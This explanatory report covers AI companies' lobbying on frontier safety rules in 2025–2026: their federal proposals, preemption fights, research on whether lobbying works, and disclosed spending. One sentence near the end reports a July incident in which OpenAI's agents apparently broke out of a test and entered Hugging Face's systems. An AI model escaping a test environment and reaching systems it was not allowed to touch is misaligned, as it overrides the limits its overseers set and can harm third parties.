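# How AI companies lobby on safety regulation and safety funding, and what has worked

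## What AI companies want from lawmakers, and how lobbying works

AI companies lobby to shape the safety rules for testing, releasing and securing their most capable models. In the United States, the dispute is mainly about a few laws and bills. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to report safety incidents and publish how they manage their models' gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons. Congress has passed nothing comparable. The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Trahan was still reworking it in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

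These laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Several bills identify them by how much computation they use for training. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

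Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), describes misalignment as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries, whether or not it has any consciousness or malice. Safety research is broader and includes alignment, testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring and protection against misuse. A government or company can therefore spend heavily on safety but little on alignment.

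### The channels of influence

Lobbying in the strict sense is direct contact with lawmakers, their staff or officials to influence a law or policy. US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to register and to report every quarter what they spent, which issues they raised and which bodies they contacted. The contact may be a meeting, a phone call or a marked-up copy of a bill, and lobbyists often time a policy paper to coincide with it. OpenAI published its proposal for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Companies lobby the executive branch too. Lau and colleagues describe months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

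Committee witnesses testify publicly and on the record, usually by invitation, and then answer questions that their company did not choose. Testifying can help or hurt the company. Nvidia sought Democratic lobbyists and outside counsel ahead of Huang's scheduled hearings in December 2026.

Government agencies also ask for written comments before they adopt a policy, and anyone may submit them. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already displaces some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

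Trade associations argue on behalf of many companies at once. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut in 2026, first at a committee hearing and then in a letter asking Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but Lamont signed the bill. Associations also supply economic estimates. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Member companies get their case made without signing their names, so outsiders can seldom tell which members wanted a particular letter sent.

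A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its spending can change who holds office and frighten current officeholders. In WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, the independent researcher Molly White argues that AI super PACs aim largely to send a message to other candidates considering taking a side on regulation.

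Undisclosed-donor groups are nonprofits that can spend on politics without naming their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats these groups and super PACs as the two main routes for corporate election spending. Campaign Legal Center wants stricter limits on political money. Donors can still name themselves, as Anthropic did when it announced a $20 million contribution to Public First Action, a nonprofit with ties to pro-regulation super PACs.

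In partnerships, company and government staff work on the same problem. The main American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that tests models before release, under agreements with their developers. Such work can let a company influence how the government measures danger, quite possibly without mentioning a bill.

Voluntary commitments are promises that companies make about their own conduct, such as publishing a safety framework. They can prevent a law or become the basis for one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills through June 2026, found that the most demanding bills made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Company influence could explain this pattern, but it is equally consistent with lawmakers preferring duties already shown to be workable.

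### What the main actors ask for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published plans for federal regulation in June 2026. All three accept some binding rules for the most capable models, but they disagree about what should happen when a model looks dangerous.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to require CAISI evaluation before public release, once the office has the expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. In a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) concludes that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded.

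Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes giving government the power to block or deter dangerous releases. It suggests remedies ranging from fines to a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. This is considerably stronger than OpenAI's plan, but one of the framework's optional safeguards would narrow the difference by forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only on one of a few listed violations, such as an independent evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

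Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a private regulator, funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency, modeled on the body that polices American stockbrokers. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. At first, auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own published framework. The company could respond to problems before the report became final, and the report would go to the regulator confidentially. Under Anthropic's proposal, by contrast, evaluators would publish their reviews.

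The three also define the frontier differently. Anthropic would set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, but would cover only companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Google accepts 10^26 as a placeholder until someone devises a measure of what a model can do.

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Ordinary preemption can override even stricter state laws, while floor preemption overrides only weaker ones. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, and Lehane says the company will back state bills until Congress acts. Anthropic opposes any override unless the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and even then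 would limit the override to the specific functions that Congress takes over. Both positions depend on the federal law, so the companies disagree mainly about how good it must be. Khan adds that Congress can override state laws in a day, but the evaluation methods and qualified auditors that should replace them may take years to develop.

Safety groups have mostly fought over the same question of whether federal law should override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier Obernolte–Trahan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged that as written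 it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports safety legislation at both the federal and state levels, and its senior policy manager set out its case in Fortune (2026).

| Actor | What it asks for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compulsory federal testing without power to block releases; override of state laws on the same risks once a federal framework exists; tighter chip export controls | Own statements: OpenAI, June; Lehane, September |
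| Anthropic | Testing, independent evaluation and government power to block or deter releases; no override without an equally strong federal law | Own statement: Anthropic, June |
| Google | Industry-funded regulator under federal oversight; confidential audits; federal government in the lead | Own statement: Google, June |
| Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital firm) | A national approach; defeat of policies that "stifle innovation" | Mission of Leading the Future, a super PAC it helps fund: WUWM |
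| Meta | Influence over AI policy in Texas and California | Its super PAC funding: WUWM |
| Nvidia | Permission to sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers | Its lobbying: Lau and colleagues |
| Safety advocacy groups | Federal and state safety laws; no freeze on state laws without adequate federal safeguards | Alliance for Secure AI in Fortune; Public First Action in WUWM |

Political donations are weaker evidence of a position than a published plan. Meta's donations show where it wants influence, but not which clauses it wants. A company and its executives can also support different sides. Lehane lists the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a main funder of Leading the Future, whose side ran an advertisement attacking laws like the RAISE Act as a "chaotic patchwork".

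A company that asks for regulation invites suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation toward its own interests and away from the public's. OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 in August 2026, which Fortune (2026) described as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* is sceptical, arguing that a well-resourced frontier lab already does everything on OpenAI's list. If so, the rules would add little to OpenAI's costs but might be expensive for a newcomer. Lehane responds that the duties would fall only on a handful of rich laboratories, which now largely write their own rules.

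Khan doesn't think that resolves the question, since audits and evaluations could still impose costs on a startup trying to enter the frontier group. The effect depends largely on where the threshold is set and who pays. The same question applies to Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds, and even more to a regulator with industry representatives on its board. Khan worries more about measurement. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the developers, and even a neutral law would in effect be the industry's if it relied on benchmarks the industry made. Still, a company's support for a rule doesn't prove capture, because a rule can suit a large company and also protect the public.

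### Four tests of effectiveness

People who call a lobbying campaign effective may mean any of four things, each harder to show than the one before:

1. The lobbyist got a meeting.
2. The text of the bill changed in the direction the lobbyist wanted.
3. The bill passed or died as the lobbyist wished.
4. This would not have happened otherwise.

A hypothetical state bill, the Model Audit Act, would require frontier developers to commission an outside audit before every major release. A company writes to the committee chair to oppose it, and its lobbyist meets the chair's staff. The sponsor then reduces the requirement to one audit a year, but the bill still dies in committee.

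A calendar entry proves that the company got its meeting. Comparing the company's letter with the two versions of the bill shows that the text changed toward what the company wanted, although a university or a rival firm may have asked for the same amendment. The legislature's records show that the bill died. The company did well on all three measures, and its lobbyist will probably report them as successes.

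The bill's failure doesn't show that the letter killed it, because most bills fail. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about 12 percent. The count covers AI bills of every kind, so it is only a rough guide, but at that rate a company that wrote letters against 100 typical bills would see about 88 of them fail even if the letters had no effect. Even if the letters halved each bill's chance of passing, to 6 percent, about 94 bills would fail, and the letters would have caused only about 6 of those failures.

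Companies don't choose bills at random, which makes their influence harder to estimate. If they mostly send letters opposing bills that are likely to pass, the ordinary failure rate overstates how many of those bills would have failed anyway. It understates that number if they mostly oppose bills that other opponents have already all but defeated. The Model Audit Act might have failed because the governor threatened a veto, auditing looked expensive, or the session ran out of days. Counting letters also misses influence that leaves no record, such as when a sponsor expects a company's opposition and drops the strictest clause before introducing the bill.

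Better evidence would indicate what would have happened without the lobbying. Nobody can observe that directly, but a researcher can look at what happened to similar bills that drew no letter, how the committee's members intended to vote before the letter arrived, or what the chair wrote to colleagues at the time.

Claims about advocacy groups' influence need the same caution. On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which moved the bill toward what safety and privacy groups had asked for. But Democrats had won both houses of Congress earlier that month, and a Democratic sponsor might have made the change without hearing from those groups.

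A real case in Utah resembles the invented one, except that the letter came from the White House. In February 2026 the administration wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier safety bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and that it died in the Senate. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia withdrew it. The two accounts are compatible, and the letter is the most likely cause, but neither account shows how the Senate would have voted without it.

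## What experiments and statistical studies show about lobbying in general

We can't observe what the Utah Senate would have done without the White House letter. Political scientists have come closer to this kind of comparison elsewhere by persuading an advocacy group to choose at random which legislators it contacts. If the legislators it contacted later behave differently from the others, the contact probably caused the difference. These experiments are few and mostly small, and none concerned AI. Other researchers use statistics to study real campaigns. This gives them many more cases, but lobbyists choose which issues and legislators to target, so it is harder to tell whether the lobbying caused the outcome.

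### Whom lobbyists visit, and why

Two older theories treat lobbying as a way to change what legislators do. In the exchange theory, interest groups trade campaign money for votes or favours. In the persuasion theory, lobbyists change legislators' positions by giving them information about voters or a policy's consequences. Both theories suggest that lobbyists should concentrate on undecided legislators, since there is little point in buying or arguing for a vote they already have.

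Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, start from studies going back to the 1960s, which found that lobbyists call mostly on their firm supporters. The exchange theory, in which contributions buy votes, doesn't explain this well. It also has trouble explaining why votes cost so little. One careful study estimated that only $180 in extra contributions bought a vote on the 1985 farm bill, and Hall and Deardorff remark that at such prices legislators were practically giving their votes away. Nor does the theory explain why groups with no money to give also get meetings and invitations to testify.

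Their own explanation is that lobbying is mainly a legislative subsidy, in which lobbyists supply information, drafting and labour to lawmakers who already agree with them. A legislator cares about more issues than her office has time to work on, while a lobbyist works on only a few. The lobbyist can give her a policy analysis, a count of likely votes or a draft amendment, which helps her get further with something she already wanted to do.

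Suppose one office spends 20 of its 100 weekly staff hours on air pollution and another spends 60. A lobbyist saves each office 10 hours by giving it finished research. Hall and Deardorff assume that each office divides the saved time as it already divides the rest, so the lobbyist gains 2 hours of work on air pollution from the first office and 6 from the second, which is the stronger ally. They think most lobbying in practice is closer to a matching grant, because the help is useful only if the office works too. For example, a lobbyist can write an amendment, but a member has to propose it and her staff have to find support for it, perhaps by dropping other work.

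| Theory | What the lobbyist supplies | Whom the lobbyist should visit | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Campaign money | Undecided legislators | Votes |
| Persuasion | Information about voters or consequences | Undecided legislators, and weak allies whom the other side is courting | Positions, and then votes |
| Legislative subsidy | Research, vote counts, drafting, labour | Strong allies, especially committee chairs and majority leaders | How hard allies work |

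Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' minds. They expect this when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely and its result is in doubt, but they consider that combination fairly uncommon.

The subsidy theory fits the pattern of visits well, but it was built to explain that pattern, so the fit is weak evidence for it. A better test is whether allies who receive help go on to draft, amend and organise more. The theory also implies that studies of legislators' votes will underestimate lobbying's effect. This is plausible, but it makes the theory rather hard to refute, since a study that finds no effect on votes is consistent with it. Researchers still disagree about how lobbying works. In a working paper on trade lobbying, Serlin and You (2026) write that the exchange view still dominates their field despite a large body of evidence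 on how lobbying works in practice.

### Do donations get a meeting?

Donors tend to give to legislators who agree with them, and legislators tend to meet people who agree with them, so donors would get more meetings even if nobody in Congress cared about their money. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with an experiment in the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, wanted 191 members of the House, all from one party, to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. It emailed each office to request a meeting with about a dozen local members of the group, all of whom had given to political campaigns. It described them as "local campaign donors" to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest.

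The wording made little difference to whether the office agreed to a meeting. About 48 percent of the offices that knew about the donations agreed, against 43 percent of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. It made much more difference to who attended. In the donor group, 8 of 64 offices (12.5 percent) sent the member of Congress or the chief of staff, against 3 of 127 (2.4 percent) in the other group. Kalla and Broockman calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, but the counts are small. For members of Congress alone, the count was 5 against 3, which is suggestive at best.

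The email didn't mention how much these people had given or to whom, and Kalla and Broockman expect large donors who hand over cheques in person to do at least as well. They also point out that an office might have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. In an earlier laboratory study, however, 69 congressional staff drew up a mock schedule and favoured constituents, but gave no significant preference to people linked to a political action committee (a fund that gives money to candidates), according to *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide to this research by the education group 50CAN. The field experiment deserves more weight, because staff who know that researchers are watching have good reason to look impartial.

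The experiment provides almost no evidence about effects on policy. Congress never voted on the bill, and only nine of the legislators cosponsored it during the study, with the same proportion in each group.

### Do messages change a legislator's position?

In New Hampshire, the political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He randomly chose which legislators would receive emails from the coalition's supporters, then tracked two important votes. According to 50CAN, the emails had a significant positive effect on both. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the effect at 20 percentage points, although one of its footnotes gives 12. Bergan himself called the effect "substantial" in his conclusion, which is reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work?* (2009).

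This is a surprisingly large effect for a campaign that sent each legislator about three emails. But a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails may be more than a legislator there usually gets on a bill. The sample was also small, at 120 legislators according to 50CAN. If Bergan split them evenly, a simple comparison of the two groups would have a margin of error of up to 18 points, so the true effect could be well below 20 points.

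Bergan and his colleague Richard Cole then tried telephone calls in Michigan, where an anti-bullying group was campaigning for a school safety bill. They assigned each of the state's 148 legislators to receive 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls. Bergan (2015), *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reports that calls made legislators 11 to 12 percent more likely to support the bill, regardless of their party or how competitive their district was. Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22, but the experiment was too small to show whether the number of calls matters.

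In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) found no such effect in four experiments, run between 2016 and 2018, in which lobbyists contacted legislators. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed randomly chosen legislators in person about a random selection of 16 bills. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he had briefed them on and 16.3 percent of those in the comparison group. In the other three experiments, all in a northern state, a college's lobbyist and the president of a college association emailed legislators about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. Between 0 and 3 percent of the legislators who received the lobbyists' research tweeted support, no more than among those who didn't receive it.

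The most obvious reason the two sets of results might differ is the sender. Legislators need their constituents' votes and know that lobbyists have an interest to promote. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan (2020) that compared the two more directly. A call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support its bill, while calls from constituents showed some sign of working. The messages also differed in content, since Bergan's emails told legislators that some of their voters cared, whereas the lobbyists explained how a programme worked and what it cost.

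Bergan also measured votes, which legislators have to cast anyway, whereas tweeting about a budget line is optional and hardly anyone did it. A contested vote on workplace smoking probably met Hall and Deardorff's conditions for persuasion.

In two of the three northern experiments, the comparison group also received an email from the lobbyist asking for a tweet, and lacked only the page of research. Those two therefore tested whether a fact sheet helps, which is a much narrower question than whether lobbying works. All three experiments left out party leaders, and the last also left out key committee leaders. The first left leaders out because the lobbyist needed to be sure of reaching them. If the subsidy theory is right, lobbying would have had the most effect on these leaders. The bills were also largely finished by the time the lobbyists made contact, so any influence on the drafting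 had already happened.

The southern experiment had none of the problems with emails and tweets, but it was imprecise. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points in cosponsorship to a rise of 3. Camp and colleagues emphasize a comparison with a legislative staffer, who gave the same briefings and seemed to get better results. His raw advantage over the comparison group was about 10 points, but he happened to get more of the popular bills. Correcting for this reduced his advantage to 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true difference could be zero.

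Relationships may matter more than fact sheets or briefings. Camp and colleagues also report an experiment by Grose and co-authors (2022), in which lobbying a legislator's staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, while the same pitch in the capitol building had no effect. Messages from the public don't always work. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* looked at opinions that New Hampshire residents submit online and found no apparent effect on committee votes for most bills, with possible exceptions for obscure or less partisan ones. That finding is only a correlation, and people may write most about bills on which legislators have already made up their minds.

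### Spending, connections and the advantage of blocking

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and drew on interviews with more than 300 people involved in them. About 60 percent of the campaigns studied failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

Money can matter even when spending does not predict who wins. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that the book's authors were themselves sceptical that money is useless, because rich groups often oppose each other and poor groups often have rich allies. If two industries each spend $5 million on opposite sides of a bill, their spending does not predict the outcome, but either might lose if it stopped. Wealthy groups may also have won earlier disputes and now be defending rules that suit them.

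Outcomes did depend on which side wanted change. A bill has to get through committees, floor votes, a second chamber and usually an executive's signature, and its opponents need to stop it only once. If a bill has an 80 percent chance of passing each of five stages, its overall chance is about 33 percent. A supporter who makes one stage certain raises this to 41 percent. An opponent who halves the chance at one stage lowers it to 16 percent, and one who wins over the chair controlling a stage can reduce it to zero.

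Researchers can seldom test whether lobbying affects the progress of individual bills, because few legislatures publish the position each group took. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) relies on records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which do publish them.

The effect of connections is easier to isolate, because former aides rarely cause a senator to leave office. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 percent. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more powerful. The lobbyists' knowledge of policy hadn't suddenly changed, so clients must have been paying partly for access. However, the study measures what clients believed the access was worth, and they may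 have been wrong about what it got them.

### How a tiny effect can pay

Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied federal energy legislation and the industry's lobbying in the Congress of 2007–2008. She estimated that lobbying spending had a very small effect on a policy's chance of enactment, yet returned over 130 percent on average. Both findings can hold because a policy can be worth so much to a firm that even a small change in its chance of enactment is worth more than the lobbying cost. The estimate depends on her model of how firms decide what to spend.

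Suppose a company spends $1 million opposing a hypothetical bill that would cost it $500 million and has a 30 percent chance of passing. The company breaks even if its lobbying reduces that chance by only 0.2 percentage points, since 0.2 percent of $500 million is $1 million. If the lobbying reduces the chance by half a point, to 29.5 percent, the expected saving is $2.5 million and the return is 150 percent. Yet the lobbying would change the outcome in only one of every 200 such campaigns.

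No outsider could detect this effect, because by the usual statistical standards a researcher would need about 130,000 bills that the company had lobbied against and as many that it hadn't. All the AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 amount to less than 1 percent of that. Lobbying could therefore be an excellent investment even if small studies find no effect. But a high return doesn't mean that lobbyists usually decide what becomes law.

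Advocacy groups can make the same calculation, but with less certain numbers. *Writing Your Representatives* deliberately reduces Bergan's effects and estimates that changing one outcome in the Michigan legislature would take about 17,000 messages and $440,000 worth of volunteers' time. For Congress, the essay scales this up by population and doubles it, which gives 2.2 million messages and $58 million. It considers a federal version of SB 53 or the RAISE Act worth that cost. But the range for Congress is $4 million to $500 million, and the estimates rely on two experiments, each involving a single state bill. The benefits also go to the public, so an advocacy group has to find donors for a campaign that a company could justify by its own expected savings.

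### What to expect of AI lobbying

If the subsidy theory holds for AI, companies should put most of their effort into lawmakers who already like their proposals, particularly sponsors and committee leaders. OpenAI's lobbyists would be more useful to a member who wants a federal testing law than to one who has never thought about it. Their influence should show up in a bill's wording and in who supplied its technical definitions. Interviews with AI policy experts might uncover that influence, but voting records won't. Safety groups can work in the same way, even if they have less to spend than the companies, because an overstretched sponsor may welcome an engineer who can explain what 10^26 operations means.

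Because blocking a change is easier than winning one, AI companies should do better at killing new state bills than at persuading Congress to override the California and New York laws, even with the same lobbyists and budget. An override would itself be a change, so its opponents would have the advantage.

Donations to AI super PACs probably get donors meetings with senior officials, although these sums are far larger than any Kalla and Broockman tested. Whether the super PACs' advertisements sway voters is a separate question. Messages from constituents should have the most influence in state legislatures, on bills that haven't yet become partisan. Members of Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so a few dozen calls about AI are unlikely to affect them as much as constituents' calls affected legislators in Michigan.

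Total spending is probably a poor guide to who wins, because opposing campaigns partly cancel each other out and companies may spend the most when they expect to lose.

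## What lobbying disclosures show about AI companies' spending

AI companies' quarterly lobbying reports to Congress are the best public record of who lobbies the federal government and how much they spend, but the reports contain little about what the companies asked for.

### What a report contains

Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1,560,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. The law requires an honest estimate to the nearest $10,000, and a company gives only one figure for everything it lobbied on. The report also lists broad issue areas, specific subjects, the government bodies contacted and the lobbyists' names. Anthropic listed three areas (the computer industry, science and technology, and defence) and contacted both houses of Congress and the White House.

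The report also lists new lobbyists' past government jobs. Three of Anthropic's seven lobbyists were new. One was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, after about twelve years with Senator Murray. Another was a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026. Clients seem to pay for connections like these, judging by how much revenue lobbyists who were Senate aides lose when their old boss leaves office. But the report doesn't show which officials each lobbyist spoke to.

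Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter covers seven areas and adds the Commerce and Treasury departments. It lists 25 subjects under the computer industry, including chip exports, health care, military procurement and the effect of AI on jobs. AI legislation, regulations and standards together take up one line. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether most of the money or almost none was spent on lobbying over safety rules.

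A company also doesn't have to state whether it supports or opposes a bill. Readers have to look for that in the company's public positions, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

Federal totals also leave out most state and foreign lobbying. California and the European Union keep their own registers, so what a company spent in Sacramento on SB 53 or in Brussels on European rules usually isn't counted. Federal totals also exclude election money, such as the more than $180 million that Campaign Legal Center says AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups before the 2026 midterms. Safety groups such as the Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026) file the same form, so their reports have the same gaps.

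### How much the companies spent

The table gives the reported totals in millions of dollars. Anthropic's figure for the first quarter of 2026 comes from its own filing. Most of the others come from three Axios articles about the filings: *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

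Several of the other figures come from the campaign group Issue One. Its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers Nvidia and Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. Tech Oversight Project's *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* repeats Issue One's first-quarter counts for Nvidia and Microsoft, and Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* repeats the group's counts for three of the yearly totals.

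*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports Meta's lobbying spending for the third quarter of 2026, and the news site Infobae reports the figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (UA.News, 2026) gives only a minimum for Microsoft.

| Period | Meta | Google | Microsoft | Nvidia | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
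| Q1 2025 | — | — | — | — | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | just over 1.0 | — |
| All of 2025 | 26.29 | — | — | almost 5.0 | 3.1 | just under 3.0 |
| Q1 2026 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.56 | 1.0 |
| Q2 2026 | 5.99 | 3.57 | 2.69 | 1.25 | 1.97 | 1.2 |
| Q3 2026 | 5.9 | — | at least 2.0 | 2.15 | 2.11 | 1.53 |

A dash marks a missing figure. The second and fourth quarters of 2025 are included only in the yearly totals.

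Anthropic's spending has grown faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic reported only $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024, according to Legilist, a site that lists lobbying filings. But that was the first report from its own staff, and Anthropic had paid one outside lobbying firm, Aquia Group, as early as March 2023, according to Legis1.

Older technology companies still account for most of the lobbying spending. Issue One counted $41.8 million in the first half of 2026 for 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations, only 10 percent more than a year earlier. *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI nearly doubled its spending over the same period and Anthropic nearly tripled its own. Spending by the companies most concerned with frontier safety rules is therefore growing quickly from a small base,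 while Meta spends the most and lobbies on many issues besides AI.

Nvidia's lobbying spending has fluctuated. It spent $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, a few months before the administration agreed to let it sell H200 chips to China, then about $1.3 million in each of the next two quarters with available figures. The company may have cut back because it had secured the chip sales, but a few quarters of data aren't enough to establish that, and its spending rose again over the summer.

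Counts of lobbying spending for the same quarter can differ by more than some of these companies spend. For the second quarter of 2026, Issue One gives $5.3 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, while Axios gives $3.57 million for Google. The two counts for Microsoft are about $3 million and $2.69 million. Comparisons over time should therefore use a single source.

### Two totals for one quarter

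The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) after the third-quarter filings came out. According to Infobae, POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent about $7.5 million combined, but the three companies' own filings total $5.79 million.

Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. The form lets an organisation calculate its lobbying costs using the definitions in the lobbying law (Method A) or those in the tax code (the other two methods). OpenAI and Anthropic used Method A, while Nvidia used a tax code method, which also counts lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the public. Nvidia's $2.15 million may therefore include work that Anthropic's $2.11 million leaves out, so we can't tell from these figures which company spent more on federal lobbying.

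The methods make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain POGO's higher total. The three filed amounts add up to $5.79 million whichever method each company used, so POGO must have adjusted them or added something. It may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. If so, it probably counted some money twice, because a company's own report is supposed to include what it pays those firms.

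Nvidia probably doesn't explain the whole gap either. Infobae puts Nvidia's spending for 2026 so far at $6.04 million, while the three quarters in the table add up to $4.7 million. That $1.34 million difference over three quarters is smaller than the $1.71 million gap in the third quarter alone, so if Infobae's figure comes from POGO's count, some of that gap would have to come from OpenAI or Anthropic.

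The increase in spending is much less doubtful than the amount spent. POGO's combined figure rose 23 percent from the second quarter to the third, and the filed totals rose about 31 percent.

### Which issues the companies listed

UA.News, repeating The Verge's reporting, describes what Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia listed in the third quarter. The entries for the other three companies come from Axios' accounts of earlier filings. Each entry shows only part of a longer list.

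| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Issues listed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Third | AI clauses in a child safety bill; export controls; who pays for data centres' electricity; an executive order renaming AI "superintelligence" |
| OpenAI | Third | Cybersecurity testing of frontier models; AI safety oversight; antitrust protection for sharing information; copyright |
| Nvidia | Third | Export controls; competition policy; responsible AI design; quantum computing; 6G networks |
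| Meta | Second | Child safety; privacy; AI transparency; energy infrastructure |
| Google | First | Child safety; copyright; chips; AI workforce training |
| Microsoft | First | AI in education; tax; digital trade; child safety; patents; cloud computing; copyright |

OpenAI's list is the closest to frontier safety. Its antitrust item matters because rival companies that exchange information about dangerous model behaviour could be accused of collusion. Legal protection would make them more willing to warn each other, though a loosely written exemption might also protect cooperation unrelated to safety.

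Infobae notes that OpenAI's cybersecurity agenda followed the July incident in which its agents broke out of a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident probably made the subject more urgent, but OpenAI was already asking for federal testing when it published its plan in June. Axios' summary of OpenAI's second-quarter filing mentions copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. OpenAI could have reported any lobbying for the plan that quarter under "cybersecurity", so a new phrase in a filing doesn't necessarily mean the lobbying is new.

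Anthropic's spending rose while it was in serious disputes with the government about its own business. In the first quarter it was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and it listed defence procurement, supply-chain risk and acceptable use among its lobbying subjects. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the company's models offline and led to hurried negotiations. Not all of Anthropic's lobbying budget should therefore be counted as spending on the strong safety laws it has publicly asked for.

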